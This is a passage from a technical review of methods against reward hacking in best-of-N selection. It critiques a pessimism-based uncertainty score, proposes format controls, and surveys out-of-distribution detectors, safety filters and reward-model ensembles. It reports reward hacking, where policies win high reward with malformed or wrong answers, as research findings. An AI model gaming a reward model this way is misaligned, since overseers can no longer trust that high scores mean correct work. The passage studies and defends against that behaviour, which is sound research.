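With 100 problems, the last step from 81% to 84% is a difference of three problems. Accuracy at the largest N was still rising at ten, the deepest setting in the test. Because the predictor grew along with the target, the test can't separate the benefit of deeper features from that of a bigger predictor.

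The comparison of six predictors, in which the two that copied the features most closely were the worst at selecting responses, also needs an error bar. The predictor that matches the paper's default settings scored 82.2% at N = 512 in that comparison, but caution scored 81.1% in the main results and 81.0% in the table of weights. If those are the same settings, accuracy moved by more than a point between runs, about ten times the ±0.1 in the main results. Three rounds of sampling don't capture the variation from retraining the predictor or choosing different problems. One of the two closest copies scored 1.1 points below the weakest of the simpler predictors, which is within that range. The other scored 2.9 points below, which is harder to attribute to chance. All six predictors beat the reward model alone by at least seven points at N = 512, so the main effect does not depend on the predictor's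 design.

Yu and colleagues also compared caution with three methods that select less aggressively. The χ²-regularised method of Huang, Block and colleagues uses rejection sampling to keep the selected responses from straying too far from the policy's distribution. Softmax best-of-N picks among the N candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a smooth version of best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates before picking the best. Caution held up better at large N than any of these methods, and combining it with them was about as stable as caution alone. Yu and colleagues report these results only as curves.

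These are reasonable baselines, but all three use only the reward model's scores, so they can limit the damage from a bad score without identifying which scores are bad. Yu and colleagues note that the χ² method struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with the best choice of N. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the softmax version reduced reward hacking under some kinds of verifier error but not all. Caution adds a second score, learned from thousands of responses to the same kind of problem in the same requested format. A fairer baseline would use those responses too.

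### Reward hacking or a missing answer line?

Caution's uncertainty score clearly carries some information about which responses count as correct. At N = 1 there is only one response to choose from, so every method starts from the same accuracy. Apart from sampling noise, that accuracy can't exceed 77.0%, the lowest peak accuracy in the table of weights. Selecting by the uncertainty score alone reached 81.3%, while selecting at random would have stayed at the starting accuracy for every N.

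But the score could produce a gain of this size without distinguishing sound calculations from unsound ones. Suppose a fraction ε of responses are unusual and the grader marks all of them wrong. If ε is about the same for every problem, avoiding these responses raises accuracy from p to p/(1 − ε). Going from 77.0% to 81.3% requires an ε of about 5%, and a lower starting accuracy would require a larger ε. If the policy omits the "####" line in one of every twenty responses and the grader requires it, a score that only detects the missing line would be enough.

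Yu and colleagues come close to this explanation when they remark that selecting by uncertainty at least filters out wrongly formatted responses. Filtering these out would raise accuracy only if the grader rejects right answers in the wrong format, or if badly formatted responses are wrong more often. Both possibilities are consistent with their description of the grading, in which a response earns its reward if and only if it gives the correct answer.

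Their case studies fit the format explanation. Besides the laundry and pet-shop problems, they include a pair of responses to a problem about loan interest and another to a problem about counting birds.

| Problem | Answer given | Right? | Has the "####" line? | Reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 50 | no (100) | no | high | high |
| Loan | 105 | no (106) | no | high | high |
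| Birds | 64.29 | no (40) | no | high | high |
| Pet shop | 45 | yes | yes | low | low |
| Loan | 106 | yes | yes | low | low |
| Birds | 40 | yes | yes | low | low |

(For the loan and bird problems, the paper labels the familiar responses "high pessimism". The accompanying text makes clear that the sign is reversed, and the table here follows the text.)

The wrong responses contain real mistakes. In the loan problem, the policy treated a monthly interest rate as a yearly one and then made a multiplication error. In the bird problem, it counted a two-day total once for each day. But every wrong response also lacks the final "####" line, and every right one has it, so we can't tell from these six cases whether the score responded to the mistakes or to the missing line. To separate the two, we would need a wrong calculation that ends properly in "####" or a right one that doesn't.

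Length is also a confound. In both the loan and the bird problem, the wrong response is longer than the right one, and a response that reaches the 500-token limit is cut off before the line appears. If prediction error is larger for long responses, selecting for low error would favour short, complete ones even if the error isn't especially sensitive to hash signs.

The paper attributes the low rewards of the well-formatted responses in the loan and bird problems to their departure from the style that dominated the reward model's training data. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the motivation for caution. If it's right, the responses with low uncertainty are the ones that are unfamiliar to the reward model. The score would then measure how typical a response is of this policy under this prompt, and the claim that it finds responses outside the reward model's training distribution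 would be backwards for these cases.

The result is still real. The prompt asked for the final line, so leaving it out is a fault, and an unusual one for a policy that normally complies. A reward model that prefers the longer response without that line is being hacked in a modest way. But the result is weaker evidence that the detector would work on other tasks. Two lines of code can check for a missing "####", and a detector that does little more than that would be of little use for essays or conversations, which have no such line.

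Format can account for large measured gains in other experiments with maths problems. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 when trained with rewards for right answers, and 19.8 points when rewarded just for putting something in the requested answer box. But random rewards also gave 15.8 points, so most of the 19.8 may have had nothing to do with format. That experiment trained a model instead of selecting among its responses, and Yu and colleagues avoided some other open models because of suspected contamination with benchmark problems. The experiment is therefore a reason to run a format control, but it isn't evidence of what the control would find.

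### A control that would separate the two

The easiest check is to measure what share of the responses the reward model selects at each N lack the "####" line. If formatting explains the fall from 79.3% to 71.5%, that share should rise by around eight points between the peak and N = 512. If it barely changes, the reward model is selecting well-formatted wrong answers, and formatting does not explain the fall.

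The decisive test is to discard every candidate that doesn't end in "####" and a number, then run best-of-N on the rest, once with the reward alone and once with caution. The filter relies only on the instruction in the prompt, so like caution it needs no labels. If the reward alone then reaches about 81% accuracy at N = 512 and caution adds nothing, the predictor was only detecting the answer format, which the filter does with less compute. If accuracy still collapses with the reward alone and caution still prevents it, the score reflects something about the content of the response.

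The result would be easier to interpret if the responses were regraded, taking the last number in each as its answer, whatever the format. This would show how many right answers the original grader rejected. Controlling for length, for example by comparing right and wrong responses of similar length to the same problem, would test whether length explains the result.

An AUROC for wrong answers would not be enough unless it controlled for format. Suppose that of 100 responses, 10 lack the required line and the grader marks them all wrong, while 17 of the other 90 are wrong for ordinary reasons. A score that detects only the missing line ranks those 10 first and orders the other 90 at random. Its AUROC for wrong answers is (10 + 17 × 0.5)/27, or about 0.69, but it is only 0.5 among the well-formatted responses.

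The shape of the curve is weaker evidence. If 10% of responses lack the line, only one in 10,000 batches of four has no well-formatted candidate, so a perfect format filter would stop improving by N = 4. Yu and colleagues call selection by uncertainty alone "slightly conservative at small N", which suggests a slower climb, and so that the score may capture more than whether the line is present. But a score that detected the missing line only imperfectly would also produce a slow climb.

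### What the experiment leaves out

Yu and colleagues write that their work provides strong evidence that caution can be an effective detector of out-of-distribution text, but they report no direct test of detection and no AUROC. Their evidence is best-of-N accuracy, but a score that detects only missing answer lines could also raise that accuracy.

The paper also omits several natural baselines. The most obvious is a majority vote, which picks the answer that most of the 512 responses give and needs neither a reward model nor a predictor. Another is a density estimate fitted to the same layer-10 features. The comparison with random targets suggests that those features matter a lot, but it can't show that prediction error is the best way to use them. A simple distance measure in the same feature space might do as well.

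Reward ensembles are also missing. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three standard ways to combine several reward models: average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Yu and colleagues argue that training several reward models is impractical, but this doesn't establish how much accuracy one loses by training a small predictor instead.

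The experiment also covers only one small policy. Two Skywork reward models of comparable size show the same rise and fall and do worse than OpenAssistant's, but the published curve for caution uses only the OpenAssistant model. A more capable policy would probably omit the answer line less often, and a better reward model might not give higher scores to responses without it. The gain should shrink in both cases if the format explanation is right, but caution should still help wherever accuracy falls with N if it detects reward hacking more broadly.

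No independent replication is known as of October 2026. Yu and colleagues said they would release their code, which would let anyone who regenerates the responses run the format control quickly. Later work has mostly pursued other remedies, such as the stopping rule, or studied pessimism at other stages. *Pessimism's Paradox*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, trained a Qwen3-14B policy on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, then let it adapt against an ensemble of reward models. Reward hacking in the second stage did more damage on GSM8K when the first stage had been more conservative. This method constrains the policy during training and doesn't change the scores, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on caution. It is evidence against Yu and colleagues' broader hope that pessimism which works in best-of-N will also work for policies in general.

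## Can density or distance in a model's representations flag unusual responses?

Yu and colleagues did not compare caution with density estimation, an older and simpler way to find unusual inputs. Density estimation fits a probability distribution to the reference set and gives a high uncertainty score to any response where the density is low. Distance methods score a response by how far it lies from the reference set. Both can use either the response's text or the numbers a network computes from it, and the choice matters a lot.

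### Why a response's own probability is a poor guide

The policy gives every response a probability, so −log π(y | x) is an uncertainty score that needs no training. But it mostly measures length, so a long ordinary answer scores as more unusual than a short strange one. Dividing by the number of tokens L gives the log-perplexity, −(1/L) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it.

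This removes most of the effect of length but not the effect of common phrasing. A stock sentence is easy to predict token by token, so its perplexity can be low even when it has nothing to do with the question. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) mentions a summariser trained on BBC articles that often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". In their own tests, perplexity separated summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from summaries of BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance.

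Flagging low-probability responses can miss unusual ones even if the policy's probabilities are perfect. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet all heads comes up only once in about 38,000 attempts, while more than 90% of attempts give between 5 and 15 tails. A detector that flags low probabilities would rate all heads as the least unusual result. In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose probability is close to the usual value, and the most probable sequence can lie outside it. A test of typicality therefore flags probabilities that are too high as well as ones that are too low.

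The same thing happens with embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. A normal distribution with unit variance in 1,024 dimensions is densest at its mean, but nearly all samples from it lie in a thin shell about 32 units from the mean. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust The Typical* that the embeddings of 10,000 harmless instructions follow this pattern closely. A text whose embedding was exactly at the centre would have the highest density but would not resemble any of those instructions.

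*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that likelihood can fail badly as an OOD detector. The paper treated posts from internet newsgroups as in-distribution and sentences from film reviews as OOD. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked more than 99% of pairs the wrong way round. The probable cause is length, since a sentence is much shorter than a post. When full-length film reviews replaced the sentences, the AUROC rose to 0.755. It was 0.912 on short commands to voice assistants, where the OOD examples were kinds of command left out of the training data.

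### Dividing by a base model

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to compare two likelihoods. If p_tuned is a language model fine-tuned on the reference set and p_base is the same model before fine-tuning, the score for a text x is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using a likelihood ratio. If we knew the distributions of OOD text, p_out, and in-distribution text, p_in, no test could catch more OOD texts at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on p_out/p_in. But we don't know p_out. Using the likelihood p_in alone assumes that p_out is uniform, which makes a string of random characters as likely as a sentence of the same length. A base model trained on a vast range of text gives a much better estimate of p_out.

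Here are some invented log-probabilities for three responses.

| Response | log p_tuned | log p_base | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and ordinary | −18 | −20 | −2 |
| Long and ordinary | −170 | −200 | −30 |
| Odd | −60 | −40 | 20 |

The long ordinary response looks the most unusual under the tuned model's likelihood. The ratio correctly identifies the odd response because length lowers the likelihood under both models, and this effect mostly cancels. Some effect of length remains because fine-tuning has made each token of the ordinary responses slightly more probable. These gains add up, so the long response looks more ordinary than the short one.

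The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 in the newsgroup test and from 0.912 to 0.993 on the voice commands. Zhang and colleagues also used it with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for maths, to detect questions on other subjects. Short questions contain too little text for the ratio to work well, so the researchers let the model answer and scored the question and answer together. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated a percentage of states and ended with "#### 30". Including the answer consistently improved detection for some kinds of short question.

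The reference set here is the text the model was fine-tuned on, which in most of these tests was human writing. In best-of-N, the policy could serve as the fine-tuned model and its own base model as the comparison. But most policies have also been trained on human preferences, so the ratio would reflect those judgements as well as familiarity. The method would then need no new labels but, like caution, would still depend on old ones.

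### Mahalanobis distance

Measuring distance between embeddings avoids the problem of adding up token probabilities. The simplest choice is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average embedding of the reference set. Its weakness is that it treats a departure of 3 units the same way in a direction where responses vary widely as in one where they hardly vary at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance of an embedding z is

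d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

When the directions are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance divides each departure from the mean by the standard deviation in its direction, squares the results and adds them up. Hofmann and colleagues credit the version for generated text to Ren and colleagues (2022), who average the embeddings of a text's tokens to get its representation, z.

Ren and colleagues also proposed a relative form. It needs a second mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, fitted to a broad collection of background text, and subtracts the distance from that collection:

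d²_rel(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities, with the background density in the numerator. It is therefore the likelihood ratio from the previous section, applied to embeddings instead of text. The background text doesn't need quality labels, but someone has to collect it.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that varies with a response's length and one with its layout. Both have mean zero in the reference set and in the background text. The length number has variance 9 in both, but the layout number has variance 0.25 in the reference set and 4 in the background text.

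| Response | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared distance from background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: (4, 0), rather long | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q: (0, 1.5), odd layout | 1.5 | 9 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| R: (12, 0), extremely long | 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

P is more unusual than Q by Euclidean distance, but Q is more unusual by Mahalanobis distance, because it is 3 standard deviations from the mean and P is only 1.3. R is the most unusual by both measures, but the relative score puts it level with P because background text varies just as much in length. Discounting length removes false alarms about ordinary long responses, but an extremely long response may be a reward hack that the detector should catch.

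The difference can be large on real embeddings. On 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.733 with the Euclidean distance and 0.944 with the Mahalanobis distance. This result is hard to reconcile with the even shell described earlier, because the two distances would rank all texts identically if the safe embeddings varied equally in every direction. The relative form of the Mahalanobis distance did much worse in their main experiments, with AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.65 on six sets of toxic text, though those experiments used different data.

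The Mahalanobis distance is attractive for caution because it does not depend on when a student network stops training. In the linear model of caution, a student that trains for long enough learns to copy the target even on rare responses, and its error disappears. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for responses with rarer features. For example, if a feature is 1 in one response out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0099, so that feature alone contributes 0.99²/0.0099 = 99 to the squared distance of a response that has it.

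The distance also has weaknesses. With 1,024 dimensions, Σ has about 525,000 distinct entries, and the 5,000 responses that Yu and colleagues collected would give only rough estimates of them. Using a single mean and covariance treats the reference set as one cloud of points. If the set contains poems and proofs, the mean falls between the two, where there may be no responses. The usual alternative is to measure the distance from a response to its nearest neighbours in the reference set, which makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud.

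### What an average over tokens hides

Averaging the token embeddings can erase what makes a response unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens each. Every ordinary text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds have an average near (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't be used to distinguish them. Long responses have a milder version of this problem. In a 200-token response, each token contributes half a percent of the average, so a wrong digit or a missing answer line may barely change it.

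Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the tokens. If the columns of Z are the token embeddings and w is a vector learned in training, the pooled embedding is

Z · softmax(βZᵀw).

The softmax turns the product of w with each token into a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens that point the same way as w get more weight, and β controls how much more.

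In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products for an ordinary text are 2 and −2, which give weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The product of w with the pooled embedding is then about 1.93. For an unusual text, both products are 0, so the weights are equal and the result is 0. AP-OOD subtracts the value from pooling all the reference tokens together, also about 1.93, and squares the difference. The ordinary text scores 0 and the unusual one about 3.7.

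The full method sums these squared differences over many learned vectors. Training minimizes this sum on the reference set plus a penalty, −Σ log‖w‖², which stops the vectors from shrinking to zero, where every text would score 0. If β is 0 and there are as many vectors as dimensions, the weights are all equal and the score is again the Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the BBC summariser, using articles and summaries from four other sources as OOD examples: CNN/*Daily Mail*, Reddit posts, casual dialogues and a collection of 38 news publications. They scored the embeddings of either the article (the input) or the generated summary (the output). The figures below are averages over the four sources. The last two columns give the share of OOD texts that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of BBC texts. Deep SVDD trains a network to map the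 reference texts close to a single point.

| Method | AUROC, inputs | AUROC, outputs | OOD inputs accepted (%) | OOD outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.64 | – | 63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.88 | 61 | 39 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.88 | 0.86 | 40 | 42 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.92 | 0.88 | 28 | 32 |
| AP-OOD | 0.99 | 0.96 | 5 | 16 |

The gain was largest on the hardest source, CNN and the *Daily Mail*, whose articles look most like the BBC's. AP-OOD had an AUROC of 0.97 on inputs from this source, compared with 0.69 for the Mahalanobis distance.

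English-to-French translation was much harder. On outputs, AP-OOD averaged 0.77, ahead of perplexity at 0.72 and the Mahalanobis distance at 0.71, but it still accepted 70% of the OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's relative success to the small number of good translations a sentence has, so a model that spreads its probability widely is probably having trouble. A wide spread means little in summarisation, because an article has many good summaries. Maths solutions are somewhere in between, since the answer is fixed but the wording can vary.

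The reference set is human text for inputs and the model's own summaries for outputs. The latter is close to what a detector for best-of-N would use, but the OOD label still depends on where the article came from, not on whether anything is wrong with the summary. In best-of-N, every candidate answers the same prompt, so a detector that recognises unfamiliar sources would not help distinguish between them. Hofmann and colleagues note that success on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect OOD text.

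### Modelling only acceptable text

*Trust The Typical* applies the same idea to safety. Ganguly and colleagues fit their detector, T3, to about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public instruction datasets and flag whatever differs from them. Most filters for harmful text learn from examples of harm, so they can miss new kinds of attack. T3 needs no labelled harmful examples, although someone still has to decide what counts as safe when selecting the reference set.

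Three off-the-shelf encoders turn each text into an embedding. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours. The neighbours of a reference text come from the reference set, and those of a test text come from the other test texts. The balls give four numbers for each test text:

- precision, which is 1 if the text falls inside any reference text's ball and 0 otherwise;
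- density, the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference texts;
- recall, the share of reference texts that fall inside its own ball;
- coverage, which is 1 if at least one reference text falls inside its own ball and 0 otherwise.

The three encoders together give twelve numbers per text. T3 fits either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around a single class) to these numbers for safe texts, then scores a new text by how poorly it fits.

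Suppose four reference texts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and k = 1, so that each reference ball has radius 1. A test text at 1.5 lies in two of the four balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 0.5. A test text at 6 lies in none, so its precision and density are both 0. If these are the only two test texts, the ball around 1.5 has radius 4.5 and contains all the reference texts, so the recall and coverage of the text at 1.5 are 1. Adding a third test text at 1.6 shrinks that ball to radius 0.1, so it contains no reference texts and both scores fall to 0. A text's recall and coverage therefore depend on the other texts in the batch. This would matter in best-of-N, where hundreds of candidates are near-copies of one another.

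On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, the version of T3 with the support vector machine reached an AUROC of 0.994. It flagged only 2.0% of safe texts at a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive ones. Ganguly and colleagues describe this as a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, which they give as 75.2%. But the lowest baseline figure in their own results is 51.7%, for Google's Perspective API, so the improvement is about 26-fold. On a set of abusive comments from news sites, Perspective beat T3 on both measures.

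A bigger concern is that the harmful texts come from each benchmark, while the safe ones always come from the held-out instruction data. On OffensEval, T3 is separating offensive tweets from harmless instructions, so a detector that had only learned to tell tweets from instructions would do very well. Inoffensive tweets would have been the right control. The tests in other languages have the same flaw, because a German text is unusual next to English instructions whether or not it is harmful.

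T3 did worse where harmful prompts look more like ordinary questions. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts seeking harmful help, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.73, while a specialised filter reached 0.85. But T3 detected attacks disguised as innocent study questions with an AUROC of 0.98, although such attacks may share a recognisable style.

The most informative result for reward models is a limitation that Ganguly and colleagues report. They took a dataset of human preferences between two responses to the same prompt, used the preferred responses as the reference set, and treated the rejected ones as OOD. No method they tried did much better than an AUROC of 0.5. They attribute this to the data, in which even the preferred responses contain a lot of profanity and the two responses in a pair have nearly identical embeddings. That reasonably explains why the test was hard, but reward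 models have to choose between similar responses to the same prompt, and typicality contributed almost nothing to that task here.

### A separate density for each prompt

All the detectors described so far compare a response with the same reference set whatever the prompt, so most would miss an ordinary-looking solution to the wrong problem. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Phillips, Wu and colleagues train a small network to predict a different density for each prompt. Its reference set contains only the policy's own responses.

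1. Sample 32 answers to each of 4,000 training prompts.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding z with an off-the-shelf encoder, and compress it to 32 numbers.
3. Record the policy's hidden state h (the activations at one layer) on the last token of the prompt, before it writes any answer.
4. Train the small network to turn h into a mixture of K normal distributions, q(z | h) = Σ π_k(h) N(z; μ_k(h), σ_k²(h)), that makes the 32 sampled answers as probable as possible. Here π_k(h) is the weight of the k-th distribution, and μ_k(h) and σ_k²(h) are its mean and variances.
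5. Score a new answer by −log q(z | h).

The mixture matters because a question can have several common answers. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, and the network predicts a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on 1 with weight 0.75 and one centred on 5 with weight 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The densities at 1, 3 and 5 are then 0.60, 0.0003 and 0.20, so the less common answer at 5 still counts as ordinary, while an answer at 3, which the policy never gives, counts as unusual. A single normal distribution centred on the overall mean of 2 would give answers at 1 and 3 the same density.

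Phillips and colleagues tested the score on seven small open models, using questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge) and an open-ended part of MMLU (exam questions). In one test, the network had to distinguish the model's answer to a question from its answer to a different one. In the other, it had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These are the ranges of AUROC across the seven models.

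| Test | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer or another prompt's | 0.895–0.989 | 0.923–0.985 |
| Right or wrong | 0.557–0.616 | 0.519–0.576 |

The network has clearly learned which answers the model tends to give to a question. This is little help in judging whether they are right, because a model's wrong answers are usually typical of it, like response D in the ticket example, which makes a common mistake in the standard layout. Phillips and colleagues attribute the weak result to predicting the density from the prompt alone, but even a perfect density estimate would have the same problem wherever the model is reliably wrong.

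The tests also account for part of the gap, because an answer to another question is usually off topic and therefore easy to spot. In a harder test, Phillips and colleagues used the density to choose among the four answer options of each MMLU question. This picked the correct option between 29% and 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models answered between 36% and 55% of the same questions correctly without seeing the options.

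The right-or-wrong test, however, may underestimate the method. Each answer was a single sample drawn at a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to its most probable tokens. Nearly all the answers were therefore typical of the model, so the score had little variation in unusualness to detect. The test also compared answers to different questions, whereas best-of-N compares many answers to the same question, including rare answers. The density might still help there, but the published results don't settle whether it does.

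The spread of the density predicted by the same network can also serve as a score. It is large when the model's answers vary in meaning, and it predicted mistakes better than the density of the answer did, with average AUROCs of 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.62 on MMLU. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for all N candidates and can't be used to choose among them. It can still help someone decide whether to trust any of the model's answers to a question.

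### Provisional labels from an unlabelled set

A method from 2024 tried to get from unusualness to correctness without labels. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from a model's own answers, an unlabelled mixture of true and false ones. They take the embedding f_i of each question and answer from a middle layer of the model, subtract the mean, and use singular value decomposition to find the k directions v_1, …, v_k in which the embeddings vary most. Each answer then gets the score

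ζ_i = (1/k) Σ σ_j ⟨f_i, v_j⟩²,

where σ_j is larger for directions with more variation and ⟨f_i, v_j⟩ is how far the answer lies along direction v_j. Answers above a threshold get the provisional label "hallucinated" (false), and the rest get "truthful". Finally, a small classifier trains on these labels as if they were real, and its output is the score used in testing.

This is nearly the opposite of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the most weight to directions with the least variation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, length varies the most. With k = 1 and the constant σ₁ left out, HaloScope would score P at 16, Q at 0 and R at 144, so it would miss Q's odd layout.

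The method assumes that false answers are a minority and lie far from the centre in the directions of greatest variation. Suppose a share p of the answers are false, and that falsehood shifts an embedding by a distance δ in one direction. The centre then lies pδ from the average true answer and (1 − p)δ from the average false one. If 10% are false, the average false answer is nine times as far from the centre as the average true one, and the provisional labels are correct. If 70% are false, the true answers are farther away and the labels are reversed. The shift must also be larger than other sources of variation, such as topic and length, or the main directions will reflect those instead of truth.

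With Llama-2-7b-chat, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best other method without labelled data reached 0.680, and a classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810. On three other sets of questions, HaloScope scored between 0.764 and 0.940. Du and colleagues also found that HaloScope's classifier did better than the raw score ζ, so it seems to have corrected for some of the errors in its provisional labels.

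To get these results, Du and colleagues used a validation set of 100 labelled question–answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. The AUROC varied a good deal between layers, and choosing settings this way favours those in which the assumption holds. Without a validation set, a developer could not tell such a setting from one where the main direction tracks length. The TruthfulQA test set also has only about 200 questions, so the 2.4-point gap between HaloScope and the classifier with true labels is too small to be sure of.

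More recent work points to a different geometry. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat each token as a choice between classes, one for every entry in the vocabulary. The model computes a feature vector z and gives each token c the value w_cᵀz + b_c, where w_c and b_c are that token's weights in the last layer. The feature's distance from the boundary at which c would overtake the current favourite ĉ is approximately

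|(w_ĉ − w_c)ᵀz + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖.

In their experiments, features from wrong responses lay closer to these boundaries than features from right ones. They therefore scale each distance by the feature's distance from an estimated centre, then average over the 1,000 most likely alternatives at each token and over the whole response. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small distance indicated a wrong response with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.632 for perplexity.

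Another of their scores can be computed with or without a reference set, so it tests whether the set helps. It measures how closely the feature vector aligns with the weights of the model's most likely token, after subtracting an estimate of the average feature. When Liu and colleagues estimated that average from the training questions of the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity. When they used a value computed from the model's weights alone, which is zero for this model, the AUROC rose to 0.661. They argue that a sample of text is a biased guide to the huge, varied data a language model is trained on. Their better scores therefore use no reference set, and measure how close the model came to writing something else, rather than how unusual the response is.

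## Does disagreement within an ensemble flag unusual responses?

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models tend to give similar scores to familiar responses, but their scores can differ more on unfamiliar ones, where the training data constrain them less. The spread of their scores, called ensemble disagreement, can therefore serve as an uncertainty score. Unlike distance or density, disagreement is meant to measure how weakly the training data constrain a response's score.

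Reward model ensembles break the restriction to unlabelled responses because every member must be trained on labelled data. The members can all learn from the same labels, and measuring their disagreement on a new response requires no further labels. Ensembles still matter here because they are the usual way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, and because RND, under strong assumptions, measures the same thing without labels.

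### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R_1, …, R_k that k reward models give a response:

- the mean, (1/k) Σ R_i;
- the minimum, min R_i;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic because they lower a response's score when the models disagree about it. The mean doesn't penalize disagreement, so one model that badly overrates a response can get it selected. In this invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5, each rule picks a different response.

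| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 4, 0 | **3** | 0 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Y | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | **2** | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | **2.25** |

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one formula:

−β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−R_i/β)].

This formula gives the smallest value, over all choices of weights, of a weighted average of the scores plus β times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. When β is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, all the weight can go to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

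With β = 1, the formula gives X, Y and Z scores of 1.07, 2.00 and 2.23, so it agrees with the variance penalty in choosing Z. The two methods can still give very different scores. With λ = 1, the variance penalty gives X a score of −1.67, lower than any of the three models gave it, but the formula with the matching β of 0.5 gives 0.55. The paper, which is purely theoretical, suggests taking β from the policy's training, where the same symbol sets the penalty for moving away from the original policy. Best-of-N has no such setting, so someone still has to choose λ.

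Pessimistic rules also require the models' scores to be on a common scale, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change it. If the third model's scores in the table were all 10 higher, its ranking of the responses would be the same, but the minimum rule would now select X. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

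A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the estimate from k members has a relative standard error of √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% with five members. A five-member ensemble would estimate the variance at less than a tenth of its true value for about 1.8% of responses, or about nine in a batch of 512. Best-of-N with a variance penalty favours these responses because the penalty on them is too small.

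### How well disagreement tracks error

Early evidence was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model several times and gave each copy a new random final layer. They then fine-tuned each copy on a different random half of a set of human comparisons between machine-written summaries. They first used disagreement among the copies to choose which comparisons to label. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on comparisons chosen at random.

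To find out why, they replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. This gave them the true probability of each preference, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose only to 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

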